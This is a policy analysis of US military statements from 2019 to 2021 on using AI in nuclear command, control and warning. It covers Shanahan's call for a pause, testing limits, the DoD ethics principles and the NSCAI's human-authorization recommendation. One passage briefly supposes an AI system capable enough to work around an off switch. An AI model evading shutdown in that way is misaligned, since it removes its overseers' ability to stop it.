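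Testing the program before using it might take a very long time. Suppose the Pentagon demanded no more than one false alarm a century. A program that just missed that standard would still have about a 5 percent chance of running for 300 years without a false alarm, so engineers would need roughly 300 years without one to be 95 percent sure that the program met the standard. They could save time by replaying old sensor data or simulating new data, but only for situations that someone had recorded or thought of. These tests would also check only for false alarms, not for real attacks that the program might miss.

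In a 2021 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Scharre saw clear value in software that sifts large amounts of data for signs of aggression. But they noted that older warning systems without AI had produced false alarms and that people tend to defer to machines, so they advised policymakers to adopt such software cautiously and train its users.

Drafting strike options is also hard to test, in this case because no one knows the correct answers. Officers could grade a program's options in wargames, but they might disagree about the grades, and they would have no real war to check them against. The program could make a serious mistake by leaving out an option. If it offered the STRATCOM commander three kinds of strike but did not list waiting for better information, the president might never hear that option. A ban on AI in launch authorization wouldn't prevent this,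 since a human would still choose from the list.

A program that relays orders does not influence the decision to launch. The War Zone, a defense news site, later quoted a general who wants AI to pick the fastest and most secure route for a message from the decision maker to the forces. He said a human operator could not tell which route was safest with signals "going in 100 different directions", some of them compromised. A ban on AI throughout NC3 would forbid this use, even though the program would not affect the president's authority as long as the codes that prove an order genuine were kept outside it.

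Relaying is also the easiest of the four to test. If engineers sent 3,000 practice messages and all of them arrived, they could be 95 percent sure that fewer than one in 1,000 would fail to arrive under the same conditions. A wartime enemy would try to change those conditions, so the tests would have to include jamming and broken links. Engineers could still run them in weeks, whereas testing the warning program would require centuries of data.

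Shanahan called launch authorization the ultimate human decision, so testing can't have been his whole point. If it had been, software could take over the decision once it passed the tests. He probably didn't want to ban AI throughout NC3 either, because he said "pause" and asked for time to test, which he wouldn't need for a technology he meant to exclude for good.

The most plausible interpretation combines the other two. A human would always authorize a launch, and AI would stay out of the surrounding system until it had proved itself. This accounts for all of his reasons. It also fits a lecture he gave that December, summarized in the U.S. Naval War College's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Tells Naval War College Audience*. Shanahan told the students that AI's most valuable contribution to defense would be to help people make better, faster and more precise decisions,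 especially in high-consequence operations. Few decisions have higher consequences than a nuclear launch, but he had just named nuclear command as his exception, so he may not have been thinking of nuclear decisions.

His choice of term doesn't settle the matter either. He said "command and control" and left out "communications", and in his 2025 article he complains that people confuse the two terms. If he was being just as careful in 2019, he meant the president's exercise of authority rather than radios and satellites. But he lists situation monitoring as part of nuclear command and control, so the term still covers the warning data. He was speaking in a live interview and was probably using the common phrase.

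### What the remark could bind

Shanahan had the authority to make the promise in the subheading, that the JAIC would not automate nuclear response, but he gave up nothing by making it because the office had no nuclear project. When he said "We do not", he was speaking for the United States, or at least its military, and he had no power to commit either.

The remark was more useful as testimony. Shanahan's job was to get the department to adopt AI faster, and he had led its best-known AI project. A reservation from him is stronger evidence about the technology than the same one from a longtime critic of military AI. It would be stronger still if he had given something up to express it.

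A public statement can also help officials who want to reduce a risk. Horowitz and Scharre argue that these officials can cite formal documents for support, such as the AI principles the department adopted in early 2020. They warn that statements lose credibility when a government acts against them. An interview answer gives officials less support than a formal document. An officer who objected to a new warning program could have quoted Shanahan, but his superior could have replied that Shanahan ran a different office and had said only that he would pause.

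Neither the Combating Terrorism Center interview nor the Naval War College's account mentions nuclear command. Shanahan also appeared on November 5, 2019, at a public conference of the National Security Commission on AI, an independent body created by Congress. DVIDS's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Speaks at AI Public Conference* (2019) provides a video of that appearance but no summary.

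Shanahan handed over the JAIC on June 1, 2020, and was due to retire from the Air Force on August 1, according to JAIC (2020). Between those dates he took part in a Mitchell Institute event. The announcement, Mitchell Institute's *Lt Gen Shanahan* (2020), listed AI projects and the Pentagon's plan to link command and control across the services, "among other topics", for discussion. He may have discussed nuclear command again at one of these two events, but no written account from his remaining months in uniform shows him repeating, narrowing or withdrawing what he said at Georgetown.

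Shanahan stayed interested in the subject. His biography at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, lists him as a member of its executive committee on AI and NC3.

### How others cited it

CSIS, a Washington think tank, put the headline "No AI for nuclear command & control" at the top of the next selection in its digest of nuclear news (CSIS, 2019). Below it, the digest printed the article's subheading and none of the quotations. Readers who didn't click through learned that the JAIC would not automate nuclear response, but not that Shanahan had spoken of a pause or of testing.

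Specialists then used the article as a source. Horowitz and Kahn (2021) listed it in the references of *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*. In *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* (Kahn 2022), Lauren Kahn proposed that the nuclear powers jointly declare that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons. To show that the declaration would require little change from them, she collected signs that they already agreed. For the United States, she cited Shanahan and an Air Force plan to put nuclear weapons on its new B-21 bomber only when a human is flying it. Shanahan, she wrote, had argued that the country "should not and would not" give algorithms control over nuclear command and control.

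"Should not" fairly summarizes Shanahan's answer on the dead hand, and "control over" is more careful wording than the headline's, since a program that only sorts warning data doesn't control anything. "Would not" goes beyond the quotations because it presents one officer's opinion as a forecast of what the United States would do. Kahn also doesn't mention that Shanahan's office had no role in the nuclear system. Her wider claim, that American practice keeps a human in charge of launch, doesn't depend on his remarks, because the president's sole authority already establishes it.

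In January 2025, Breaking Defense reported on the debate between Scharre and Mineiro and described nuclear command and control as the one area still "off-limits" to the military's experiments with AI. Neither debater wanted a machine to decide on a launch, but they disagreed about whether algorithms should process the warning data. Shanahan had left that question unclear in his answer at Georgetown.

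## How the Pentagon's AI office described the risks of AI, 2019 and 2020

Shanahan spoke only briefly about nuclear command, but as head of the JAIC he often discussed what could go wrong with military AI in general. His two main worries were that the software would not work as intended and that Russia and China would adopt AI faster than the United States. He explained the first to a Senate subcommittee on March 12, 2019, six months before the Georgetown conference. The record of that hearing, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives within the Department of Defense* (2021), also includes his written answers to senators' questions.

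### Software that fails in unexpected ways

Senator Gary Peters asked the witnesses for their biggest ethical concerns about military AI. Shanahan said the department worried most about how well the algorithms performed. He called Project Maven's algorithms brittle, an engineering term for software that works on familiar inputs but fails on slightly different ones.

Peter Highnam, the deputy director of DARPA, had already shown the senators two examples of image-recognition errors. Faint noise added to a photograph of a panda made a highly trained image classifier report a gibbon with high certainty, though people still saw a panda. A small sticker on a stop sign made a trained system read it as a speed limit sign. Highnam said that an enemy could cause such errors on purpose, and that AI did not yet have an engineering discipline behind it.

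The classifier's high certainty would be a particular problem in nuclear warning, because its errors would come without any sign of uncertainty to prompt an officer to look again.

Shanahan was much less worried about machines escaping human control. He told the senators that Maven's algorithms were "light years away" from Skynet, the computer network that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. At Georgetown, according to Breaking Defense, he called the hype about killer robots "a little dangerous" because most of it was uninformed, and said he didn't expect the worst case in his immediate future. He was just as impatient with excessive hopes. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an article for the department's blog, he wrote that AI was "not a magical solution" and compared it to electricity.

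He was right about Maven, which labeled objects in drone video. But the films combine two dangers, a machine that turns on people and a government that lets a machine launch its missiles. The second doesn't require very capable AI, and Lowther and McGiffin had proposed something close to it.

### Testing, and starting where errors cost less

Shanahan proposed testing as the remedy for bad performance. He told the senators that Project Maven had rigorously evaluated every algorithm before fielding it. In his written answers, he promised independent assessments that would look for errors, biases and unwanted outcomes before the department fielded any AI. Users would then continue to report how the software performed.

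He told the senators that he expected operators to find an early algorithm inadequate and explain what the next one needed. The JAIC would therefore learn partly by using imperfect software, which is sensible as long as the software's early mistakes do little harm.

The JAIC started with projects on helicopter maintenance and natural disasters. In his prepared testimony, Shanahan said that the department had enough data on H-60 helicopters to train algorithms and could measure whether the project succeeded. The disaster project would reuse tools from Maven to help with wildfires and hurricanes. But in his written answers, he reported that the helicopter maintenance records often had missing or incorrect entries, and that the military services recorded similar systems inconsistently. The Navy blamed some of the gaps on ships' limited bandwidth. The JAIC had experts clean up the records in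 the meantime.

In his interview with the Combating Terrorism Center, Shanahan described a progression from "lower-consequence operations" to riskier ones in combat. He put intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance in the lower-consequence group, alongside maintenance and disaster relief. That placement is debatable, because if software mislabels a vehicle in a drone video and analysts don't catch the mistake, a commander may attack the wrong target. Nuclear warning is also a kind of surveillance, and an error there could be much worse.

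### Falling behind Russia and China

The JAIC also saw danger in moving too slowly. Defense Secretary Mark Esper told Congress in July 2019 that whoever mastered AI first would dominate the battlefield for many years. "We have to get there first," he said, and Shanahan quoted him in a blog article. In an opening statement to reporters that August, which the JAIC published, Shanahan said he doubted he would ever be satisfied with the department's speed.

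During the same briefing, Shanahan gave a reason. He said he didn't want to face adversaries with a fully AI-enabled force if the United States lacked one, because he might have only "seconds and microseconds" to act. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* quotes the remark. The board, an independent committee that advises the department, was drafting ethical principles for military AI. VentureBeat's *The U.S. military, algorithmic warfare, and big tech* reports that he similarly argued that combat would become too fast for human decisions and would require some reliance on AI, after rigorous testing.

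This resembles Lowther and McGiffin's case for an automated nuclear response. Shanahan accepted the argument about speed for conventional war but, less than a month after the August briefing, rejected their conclusion for nuclear war. The two positions are compatible because a ship's crew that waits a minute to respond to incoming missiles may lose the ship, whereas a president who waits still has missile submarines at sea.

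Shanahan also argued that the United States was more careful than its rivals. In August he told reporters he did not see China or Russia putting the same emphasis on ethical, safe and lawful use. At Georgetown he said American rigor in testing set the country apart. He told the CTC that authoritarian governments could often field technology with fewer barriers and without the kind of testing the department considered essential.

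He offered no evidence for this in any of the three statements. He did not name a Russian or Chinese system that had skipped a test, or cite a document on how either country evaluates its weapons. He may have seen classified intelligence, but the public had only his word. He also did not give the senators any error rates for Maven that would let outsiders judge the American side of the comparison.

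The Defense Innovation Board came a little closer, writing that Russia was testing AI systems "in live combat scenarios" and citing a War on the Rocks article by Margarita Konaev and Samuel Bendett. Combat tests may endanger civilians, but they can also reveal faults that tests on a range would miss, so they do not show that Russia's testing was less rigorous. In fiscal year 2017, the Air Force had commissioned RAND to study, among other things, the broader question of whether ethical or cultural limits on military AI left China, Russia or the United States with weaknesses that others could exploit.

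Shanahan's claim is plausible, since the American military has to answer to Congress and a free press. But if rivals do field poorly tested AI, they might put it into their own nuclear systems, and American restraint would not prevent a resulting false alarm. He didn't address this risk in these statements.

He told the CTC that any advantage rivals gained by ignoring ethical principles would be temporary, and that careful countries would do better in the long run. That may be true over decades of competition, but it is less reassuring if a war begins while a rival still has the advantage.

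### Norms instead of arms control

At Georgetown, Shanahan said he did not use the term "arms control" for AI and found it unhelpful, because AI is largely a commercial technology. He was more interested in international rules and norms, at least as a starting point. By contrast, the foreword to the United Nations' *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a workshop report from the previous month, quotes Secretary-General António Guterres on the need for arms control to keep ahead of new technology.

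Shanahan had a point about the technology. Governments can count missile silos from space, but they can't easily tell what software a command post is running, and no one would sign a treaty against image recognition. Yet a treaty can restrict one use of a technology without restricting others. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans the use of chlorine as a weapon but allows its industrial use. Countries could similarly agree to keep AI away from launch authorization without limiting commercial AI, although they would have trouble checking compliance.

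Norms also left the United States more freedom. Shanahan told the Senate in written answers that the JAIC would work with allies on international norms "while precluding unnecessary restrictions" on American development and fielding of AI.

### The five principles of February 2020

The Defense Innovation Board proposed its principles in October 2019, after a 15-month study. Esper adopted them with changes on February 24, 2020. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, does not explain the changes.

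| Principle | Adopted meaning | Change from the board's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | Omits responsibility for "outcomes" |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | "Minimize" replaces "avoid" |
| Traceable | Relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of how the technology works | "Relevant personnel" replaces "technical experts" |
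| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life | "Effectiveness" replaces "robustness" |
| Governable | The department can switch off a system that shows unintended behavior | Omits the word "escalatory" |

Most of these principles deal with software that does something its designers did not intend, which was also Shanahan's main concern. The longer supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* gives the board's original wording of the governable principle, which covered systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The later wording omits "escalatory", the word most relevant to nuclear war. This removed a reminder to look for escalation, but it did not narrow the principle, because unintended behavior includes unintended escalation.

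The "responsible" principle requires people to exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment, which could mean approving each shot or only deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. This is looser than Breaking Defense's summary of Pentagon plans, in which humans would always make the final decision to use lethal force.

The Department of Defense does not mention nuclear weapons in its announcement or in its news story about the press briefing, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). A reporter may still have asked about nuclear command at the briefing, which lasted 46 minutes according to the department's page for the video, *DOD Officials Discuss Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020).

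PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* quotes Shanahan on the need for a way to deactivate misbehaving systems. Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020) reports that Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, expected the principles to affect everything from data collection to testing. According to SpaceWar, Shanahan also suggested that such principles might have changed "the outcome" with Project Maven, which Google stopped working on after completing its subcontract. The department needed commercial AI companies, so it had a practical reason to reassure their employees.

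The principles apply to combat and noncombat functions, and the announcement does not exempt nuclear forces, so an AI program for nuclear warning would presumably have had to meet them. The board had mentioned the nuclear enterprise only to praise the safety record of the Navy's reactors, which had run for more than 6,900 reactor-years without an accident that harmed people or marine life. It added that it was not arguing for AI in the nuclear enterprise. According to JAIC's *The DoD AI Ethical Principles*, Shanahan told reporters that writing the principles was the easy part and implementing them would be hard.

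### Dangers that got little attention

Officials often talked about trust, but mostly about people having too little of it. Highnam wanted software to explain its conclusions so that people would trust it in stressful situations. Shanahan complained that nobody would believe in office automation until they saw it work. He came closest to discussing the danger of too much trust in a written answer, which said that explainable AI would help users "appropriately trust" a system. He did not describe an officer who accepts a wrong answer because the computer is usually right. The traceable principle might help with this if "relevant personnel" includes the officer reading the screen as well as the engineers.

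Errors that pass from one system to another got even less attention. The board acknowledged in its supporting document that much is unknown about how AI systems interact with each other and with older equipment. Shanahan told reporters in August that the department faced hard decisions about "bolting on" AI to old systems, but he was talking about modernization and sunk costs. He also planned to speed up the path from sensors to weapons. Even if two programs had each passed their own tests, the first could misidentify a ship, the second could use that result to recommend a target, and the commander might see only the recommendation.

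Shanahan mentioned "both short-term and long-term AI safety" in his prepared Senate testimony without explaining what long-term safety involved. The principles require an off switch, but neither they nor his public statements address a system capable enough to work around one. He was thinking of narrow software, for which such a workaround was a remote concern.

Some outsiders had urged the board to think more broadly. VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics* describes a meeting where one speaker warned that because AI is easy to copy, the United States would lose its lead and might find the result destabilizing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, recommended tests in which people try to manipulate AI systems into making unethical decisions. Such tests could reveal weaknesses that ordinary trials miss.

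Shanahan also told the CTC that he was very concerned about deepfakes, and that opponents would find ways around each new method of detecting them. At Georgetown he said he wanted outside help with deeper philosophical questions but did not focus on them day to day, because his job was to get AI into use, which he called his "charter to field now". When he wrote about AI in nuclear command in 2025, he listed more risks.

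### Why nuclear command was an exception

Shanahan did not explain in these statements why his approach allowed AI in conventional weapons but not, for the time being, in nuclear command. The reason follows fairly easily from the approach itself, since mistakes made while learning to use AI could do more harm in nuclear command. Human responsibility alone can't explain the difference, because the department claimed to keep humans responsible for all lethal force.

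An error in a conventional weapon may kill people, but a commander can try the weapon with one unit against a few kinds of target, then withdraw it if it fails. Engineers can study the failure and build a better version. Shanahan also believed that delay was risky, because a rival with faster weapons could win battles.

There is no equivalent trial for a decision to launch nuclear weapons. The first serious mistake could kill millions of people, and switching off the software would not recall missiles already launched.

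AI could contribute to a nuclear crisis even if it were kept out of nuclear command. If an AI targeting program led American forces to sink a Chinese ship by mistake, China might retaliate, and the president could face a decision about using nuclear weapons within days.

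## What Strategic Command and other officials said, 2019 to 2021

The officials responsible for nuclear forces said much less about AI than Shanahan did, but what they said was more favorable. The most quoted remark is from Gen. John Hyten, who said, "I think AI can play an important part." As head of STRATCOM, he had a real say over NC3, which Shanahan did not. But he said this in April 2018, 17 months before Shanahan spoke at Georgetown and more than a year before the dead hand article, so he was not responding to either.

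### Hyten's full answer

The quotation comes from Breaking Defense's *STRATCOM’s Hyten On B-21, Columbia Class, NC3* (2018), based on an interview at the Pentagon. Hyten had just sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the operational requirements for the next generation of NC3, and the reporter asked how AI would affect it. Hyten said AI could play an important part, then added that anything in the nuclear enterprise needs people at "critical points", because it leaves no room for error and "somebody has to check". In this case, he said, "there have to be humans in the loop."

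Hyten did not say what part AI might play, but he gave some idea of where he wanted people. He said that when a missile alert reached him, he first asked whether it was valid and whether all the sensors were working properly, and that this was why humans sat at the radars and in the missile operations centers. His "critical points" therefore came well before the president's decision. Hyten's rule apparently would not allow the Pentagon to replace the people at the radars with software, whereas a rule that reserved only the launch order to a human would.

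Others quoted him without much of this context. Reiner and Wehsener's November 2019 War on the Rocks article, *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, gives only the sentence about an important part, without its date or the demand for humans in the loop. A reader could easily take it for STRATCOM's reply to Shanahan, though the full answer sounds about as cautious as Shanahan's.

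### A call for AI specialists

Reiner and Wehsener also quote Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, the first official here whose job was NC3 itself. She directed the NC3 Enterprise Center, which coordinates modernization of the whole system, and was also STRATCOM's chief information officer, according to her U.S. Strategic Command biography, *Ms. Elizabeth M. Durham-Ruiz*. She said the workforce needed more systems engineers, computer engineers, data scientists, cognitive scientists, and specialists in AI and machine learning, "to name a few". The article does not give the date or occasion.

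She lists AI last and does not say what the specialists would build. An office that wanted to keep AI out of most of NC3 would still need some AI specialists to judge contractors' proposals and to understand how an enemy might use AI against the network. But it would be odd for an office that had ruled AI out entirely to ask for them, so the request is modest evidence that "no AI" was never STRATCOM's policy.

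Reiner and Wehsener go further and infer that there was probably an intense debate inside the government. Their public evidence is thin. Besides Durham-Ruiz's list and half of Hyten's answer, they cite the dead hand article and a Defense Science Board task force on "National Leadership Command Capability". As Shanahan notes in his 2025 article, NC3 is only one part of that capability, so the task force's interest in AI may not have concerned nuclear weapons. Reiner and Wehsener may still be right, since most of such a debate would be classified.

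### Admiral Richard's silence

Adm. Charles Richard took over STRATCOM in November 2019, less than two months after the Georgetown conference. He would have been the natural person to endorse or correct what Shanahan said for the command.

In his written testimony to the Senate that February, *Statement of Charles A. Richard, Commander, United States Strategic Command*, Richard (2020) calls NC3 one of his top priorities. He discusses satellites, command aircraft, radio terminals and cyber defense, but not AI. He comes closest when he says that data science is proving its value to industry and that STRATCOM should use it to "model and monitor" the NC3 enterprise. He probably meant tracking how the systems depend on one another, rather than interpreting warnings or choosing targets.

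Richard also wanted to test new technologies with industry, field the promising ones quickly, and "fail fast" with the rest. Three months earlier, Reiner and Wehsener had written that this Silicon Valley motto did not apply to nuclear weapons, where nobody gets a second chance. But Richard was talking about experiments, which can fail harmlessly before anyone relies on the equipment.

At the hearing, Senator Martin Heinrich mentioned AI in passing as one of several technologies that deserved research money, according to the transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Northern Command* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2020). He then asked how the Pentagon would spend its budget for hypersonic weapons, and Richard discussed those weapons in his answer.

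Richard had a better opportunity to discuss AI on January 5, 2021, when he gave a long press briefing on NC3. The transcript comes from the Defense Writers Group (2021), which arranges such briefings at George Washington University. The group's moderator called the turnout the largest in his three years there. Reporters asked about arms treaties, aging missiles, command aircraft and the SolarWinds hack. A reporter from Breaking Defense, which had published the "No AI" headline, asked about cyber protection and the purpose of the next-generation system. Nobody asked about AI, and neither Richard nor Rear Adm. Ronald Fritzmeier, by then the director of the NC3 Enterprise Center, brought it up.

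Richard said the first stage of the new system would have a better position in space, withstand newer cyber threats, and let him "dynamically reconfigure" command and control. Another general later proposed using AI for a job similar to this reconfiguring, finding a safe route for a message through a damaged network. Richard did not say how the reconfiguring would work, and he told reporters he could not go into much detail.

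Richard's silence on AI is weak evidence about STRATCOM's plans, because he was mostly worried about old equipment, money and hackers, and secrecy kept him from describing the technology. He did not turn Shanahan's caution into a policy of his own in either the written testimony or the January briefing. In a passage on recruiting, the written testimony (Richard, 2021) mentions software and nuclear engineering rather than the AI specialists Durham-Ruiz had wanted. He did name AI in a March 2022 statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, as one of the technologies in which rivals were seeking to lead.

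### What Richard said about warning time and launch authority

Two of Richard's answers in January 2021 bear on the dead hand proposal, though he did not mention it. One reporter asked about a study of the command systems needed to warn of advanced threats, including hypersonic weapons. Richard said that much of nuclear command depends on having a certain amount of warning, and that the United States would have to make sure it still had that warning or change its posture. He evidently took attack-time compression seriously, as Lowther and McGiffin had wanted, but he did not suggest automating the response.

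Another reporter asked whether he would carry out an order from President Trump to strike Iran with nuclear weapons. Richard said that he would follow any legal order but not an illegal one. He said that who has the authority to order a strike was a political question, but his military advice was that the system had served the country well for 70 years and he did not recommend changes. Under that system the president alone decides, at the time, whether to use nuclear weapons, so Richard's advice would rule out an automatic launch, along with reforms such as requiring a second official's consent. He was probably not thinking of AI, but this is the closest he came to a position on it in that briefing.

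### How AI could enter without a decision to allow it

Richard told the Defense Writers Group that STRATCOM would improve NC3 in increments. He said the next generation is "not a thing" that arrives on one day, as a new submarine does. STRATCOM would set the operational requirements, and the military services would translate these into technical ones and buy the equipment.

Under this division of labor, AI could enter nuclear command without any senior official having to decide whether it belongs there. STRATCOM might require a radio that gets its message through jamming, and the service and its contractor might then choose a machine-learning program to do it. Fritzmeier said a board was coordinating technical standards across the department. That board would be a sensible place to set a common rule on AI, but he did not mention one.

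AI could also enter nuclear command through equipment shared with conventional forces. In July 2020, Richard said he wanted NC3 to be highly integrated with Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link forces across the services. The transcript, U.S. Strategic Command's *Interview with Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies Web Series* (2020), records him adding "Not 100 percent", because a failure in the nuclear mission would be so serious that some equipment had to be dedicated to it. In January 2021, he pointed out that no country had ever fully separated nuclear and conventional systems, and said that the first nuclear launch message had been a telegram from President Truman over ordinary channels.

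Meanwhile, Shanahan's office, the JAIC, was preparing AI for conventional command and control across the services. If the conventional and nuclear networks overlapped as much as Richard wanted, some of that software could end up in equipment that also carried nuclear messages. The JAIC could then contribute to NC3 without breaking its promise not to automate nuclear response.

### Other officials

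Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, Shanahan's successor at the JAIC, is not known to have made a comparable remark on nuclear command. In March 2021, *JAIC Chief* (Waterman, 2021) reported that Groen saw culture and process as the biggest barriers to the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The next month he held a news conference with Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who opened by warning that China was threatening America's technological lead (Rev, *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Both themes were familiar from Shanahan's time. It is unclear whether the JAIC's reservation about nuclear command continued after Shanahan left.

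Gen. Glen VanHerck, the commander of North American Aerospace Defense Command, was closer to nuclear decisions, since the officer in his post judges whether an apparent attack is real. In July 2021 he called on Pentagon leaders to use AI, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. He had practical reasons to want help sorting data, since his predecessor, Gen. Terrence O'Shaughnessy, had told senators in February 2020 that the command needed sensors from under the sea to space. If AI sorted the data from those sensors, it could affect what VanHerck told the president about an attack.

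### How many NC3 systems could use deep learning

Reiner and Wehsener tried to estimate how far AI might spread through NC3. Both worked at Technology for Global Security, a California think tank, and Reiner had been a Pentagon and White House official. They were interested in deep learning, which is machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks.

They identified about 99 NC3 systems from unclassified sources, interviewed specialists in AI and in NC3, and concluded that about 39 percent of the systems, or roughly 39, were plausible candidates for deep learning. Published estimates of the total number of systems ranged from 107 to 240, which would give about 42 to 94 candidates at the same percentage. Reiner and Wehsener mention only the higher figure, as "93-plus".

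The "plus" is partly fair, because such counts usually leave out space systems. But 93 comes from the top of their range. Richard twice said there were 204 systems, which would make the figure about 80.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the unidentified systems resemble the identified ones. There is little reason to think they do, because systems that appear in public documents may be less sensitive than those that do not. The table shows the results if none, 39 percent or all of the unidentified systems are candidates.

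| Total NC3 systems | Unidentified systems | Candidates if none of these qualify | Candidates at 39 percent | Candidates if all of these qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 (lowest estimate) | 8 | 39 | 42 | 47 |
| 160 (Larsen) | 61 | 39 | 62 | 100 |
| 204 (Richard) | 105 | 39 | 80 | 144 |
| 240 (highest estimate) | 141 | 39 | 94 | 180 |

The assumption hardly matters at the lowest total, but at Richard's total the answer could be anywhere from 39 to 144, so the analysis doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "dozens".

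The "93-plus" estimate also concerns what might be possible, so readers who took it as a forecast misunderstood it. Reiner and Wehsener write that none of the designers they spoke with said they intended to put deep learning into these systems. The two had not spoken with every designer, and some plans would have been secret.

Their main examples are a receiver terminal, the radio room on submarines and a satellite communications service, which are not directly involved in a launch decision. Deep learning might help them process signals or carry voice and data. A faulty program there could delay or garble an order, which is serious, but the system would still need a valid order from the president. They also list decision aids and false-alarm detection among the possible benefits, and those would be closer to the decision itself.

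Most usefully, Reiner and Wehsener ask what happens when many such programs depend on one another. If a warning passed through ten programs in a row, each right 99 times out of 100 and failing independently of the others, about one warning in ten would come out wrong. They also ask what would become of the requirement for two independent kinds of sensor. An infrared satellite and a radar would no longer be fully independent if the same program interpreted both.

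They add that the United States once had its own version of the rockets that the Soviet Perimeter system used to broadcast launch orders, but never connected them to anything like a dead hand, for fear of accidents. That decision has something in common with what Hyten and Shanahan said, because the United States built the communications equipment but left the launch decision to people.

### Whether the statements conflict

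If Shanahan wanted no AI anywhere in NC3, he disagreed with Hyten, who expected AI to play an important part. Excluding AI entirely would also be hard to reconcile with Durham-Ruiz's need for machine-learning engineers.

These statements don't conflict if only launch authorization is reserved to humans. Hyten could then have AI in the radios or the sensors, Durham-Ruiz could hire people to build and test it, and Shanahan could still call the use of nuclear weapons the ultimate human decision. *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that Gen. Anthony Cotton, a later head of STRATCOM, combined both positions in 2024.

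Hyten and Shanahan may have differed about timing. In 2019, Shanahan thought the technology was immature and asked for time to test it. Hyten was talking about a future system and gave no date, so both positions were compatible with years of testing.

These statements don't show that the officials shared a policy. The officials held different posts, answered different questions up to three years apart, and didn't refer to one another in these remarks. A rule that covers only launch is compatible with what they said, but Hyten wanted more. His insistence that somebody has to check would also apply to a program that advises the president.

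### When advice shapes the decision

James Johnson, a political scientist who writes about AI and nuclear strategy, is among those who object that the line between supporting a decision and making it is less clear than officials suggest. A leader who relies on a program's assessment may keep the authority to decide while the program largely determines the result. A common definition of AI, read out in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, puts systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in a single category. The same program could do any of these, depending on what people connect it to.

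Suppose a program puts the chance of a real attack at 70 percent. Its designers had to choose the probability at which the screen reads "attack likely". The president sees those words if they chose 60 percent, but not if they chose 80. The evidence and the president's authority are the same either way, but the designers have influenced the decision, perhaps years earlier, by choosing how much doubt a president should hear about.

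Some decision support requires no AI. In July 2020, Richard said that STRATCOM had begun making a formal daily estimate of the risk that deterrence would fail. Its staff drew on reports from other commands and tried to imitate how an adversary weighs its choices. Richard acknowledged that they were applying an analytic process to something "fundamentally subjective". A high estimate in a crisis might persuade a president that war was coming, whether officers or a computer had produced it.

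That is also the best reply to the objection. Presidents have always depended on advisers, and no one thinks a general who presents three options has taken over the president's authority. If influence were enough to disqualify an adviser, the president would have to read the raw sensor data himself, which would be worse. On this view, it makes more sense to ask whether AI improves the advice. Sankaran's proposed program for spotting false alarms would also influence the decision, and most people would welcome it.

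The reply works well against a ban on all AI that might affect a president's thinking. It is less convincing for a program that judges whether an attack is under way, because nobody has the data to show that its advice is better than an officer's. The president can also ask a general to explain his doubts, and another general may disagree. A program may not be able to explain its reasons reliably, and if it makes a mistake, every command post that uses it will receive the same one.

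Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, calls humans the most essential element of nuclear command and control. That role means little unless some of them can dispute the software's conclusion before it reaches the president. In June 1980, duty officers could question the main warning center's analysis because they also had some of the sensor data. An officer who saw only an AI program's summary could approve it but would have no data to check it against.

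## The 2021 recommendation that only humans authorize nuclear use

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent commission that Congress had set up in 2018, urged the government to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Hyten, Shanahan and Richard had been answering questions or testifying, and none of them had proposed a rule for the whole government. The commission made its recommendation in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, and described the rule as "existing U.S. policy". It wanted the declaration included in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the periodic statement of US nuclear policy, and wanted the United States to seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

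Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and former deputy defense secretary Robert Work was vice chair. Most of their report is about adopting AI faster. The commissioners voted to approve it on March 1 and called for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to become "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). They also opposed a treaty against autonomous weapons. Work argued that such weapons might make fewer mistakes than people, and said it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis" (Dastin and Dave, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, 2021).

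The commissioners also wanted a human to authorize conventional attacks, but they would then let a weapon complete the remaining steps by itself. They thought a rule requiring approval of every step was "neither realistic nor desirable". They wanted a public promise of human authorization only for nuclear use. The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* called this one of their "most dramatic" recommendations, although they had described it as existing policy.

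### How the wording developed

In its interim report of November 2019, the commission said it wanted to hear different views on autonomous weapons before trying to reach a judgment. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence sent theirs in *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). They asked for human oversight of any AI with "partial or full control" over highly destructive weapons, "nuclear in particular", and warned that AI failures in NC3 could endanger national security. They suggested that the first uses of AI in such complex systems should reduce risk, for example by watching for abnormal behavior and alerting staff.

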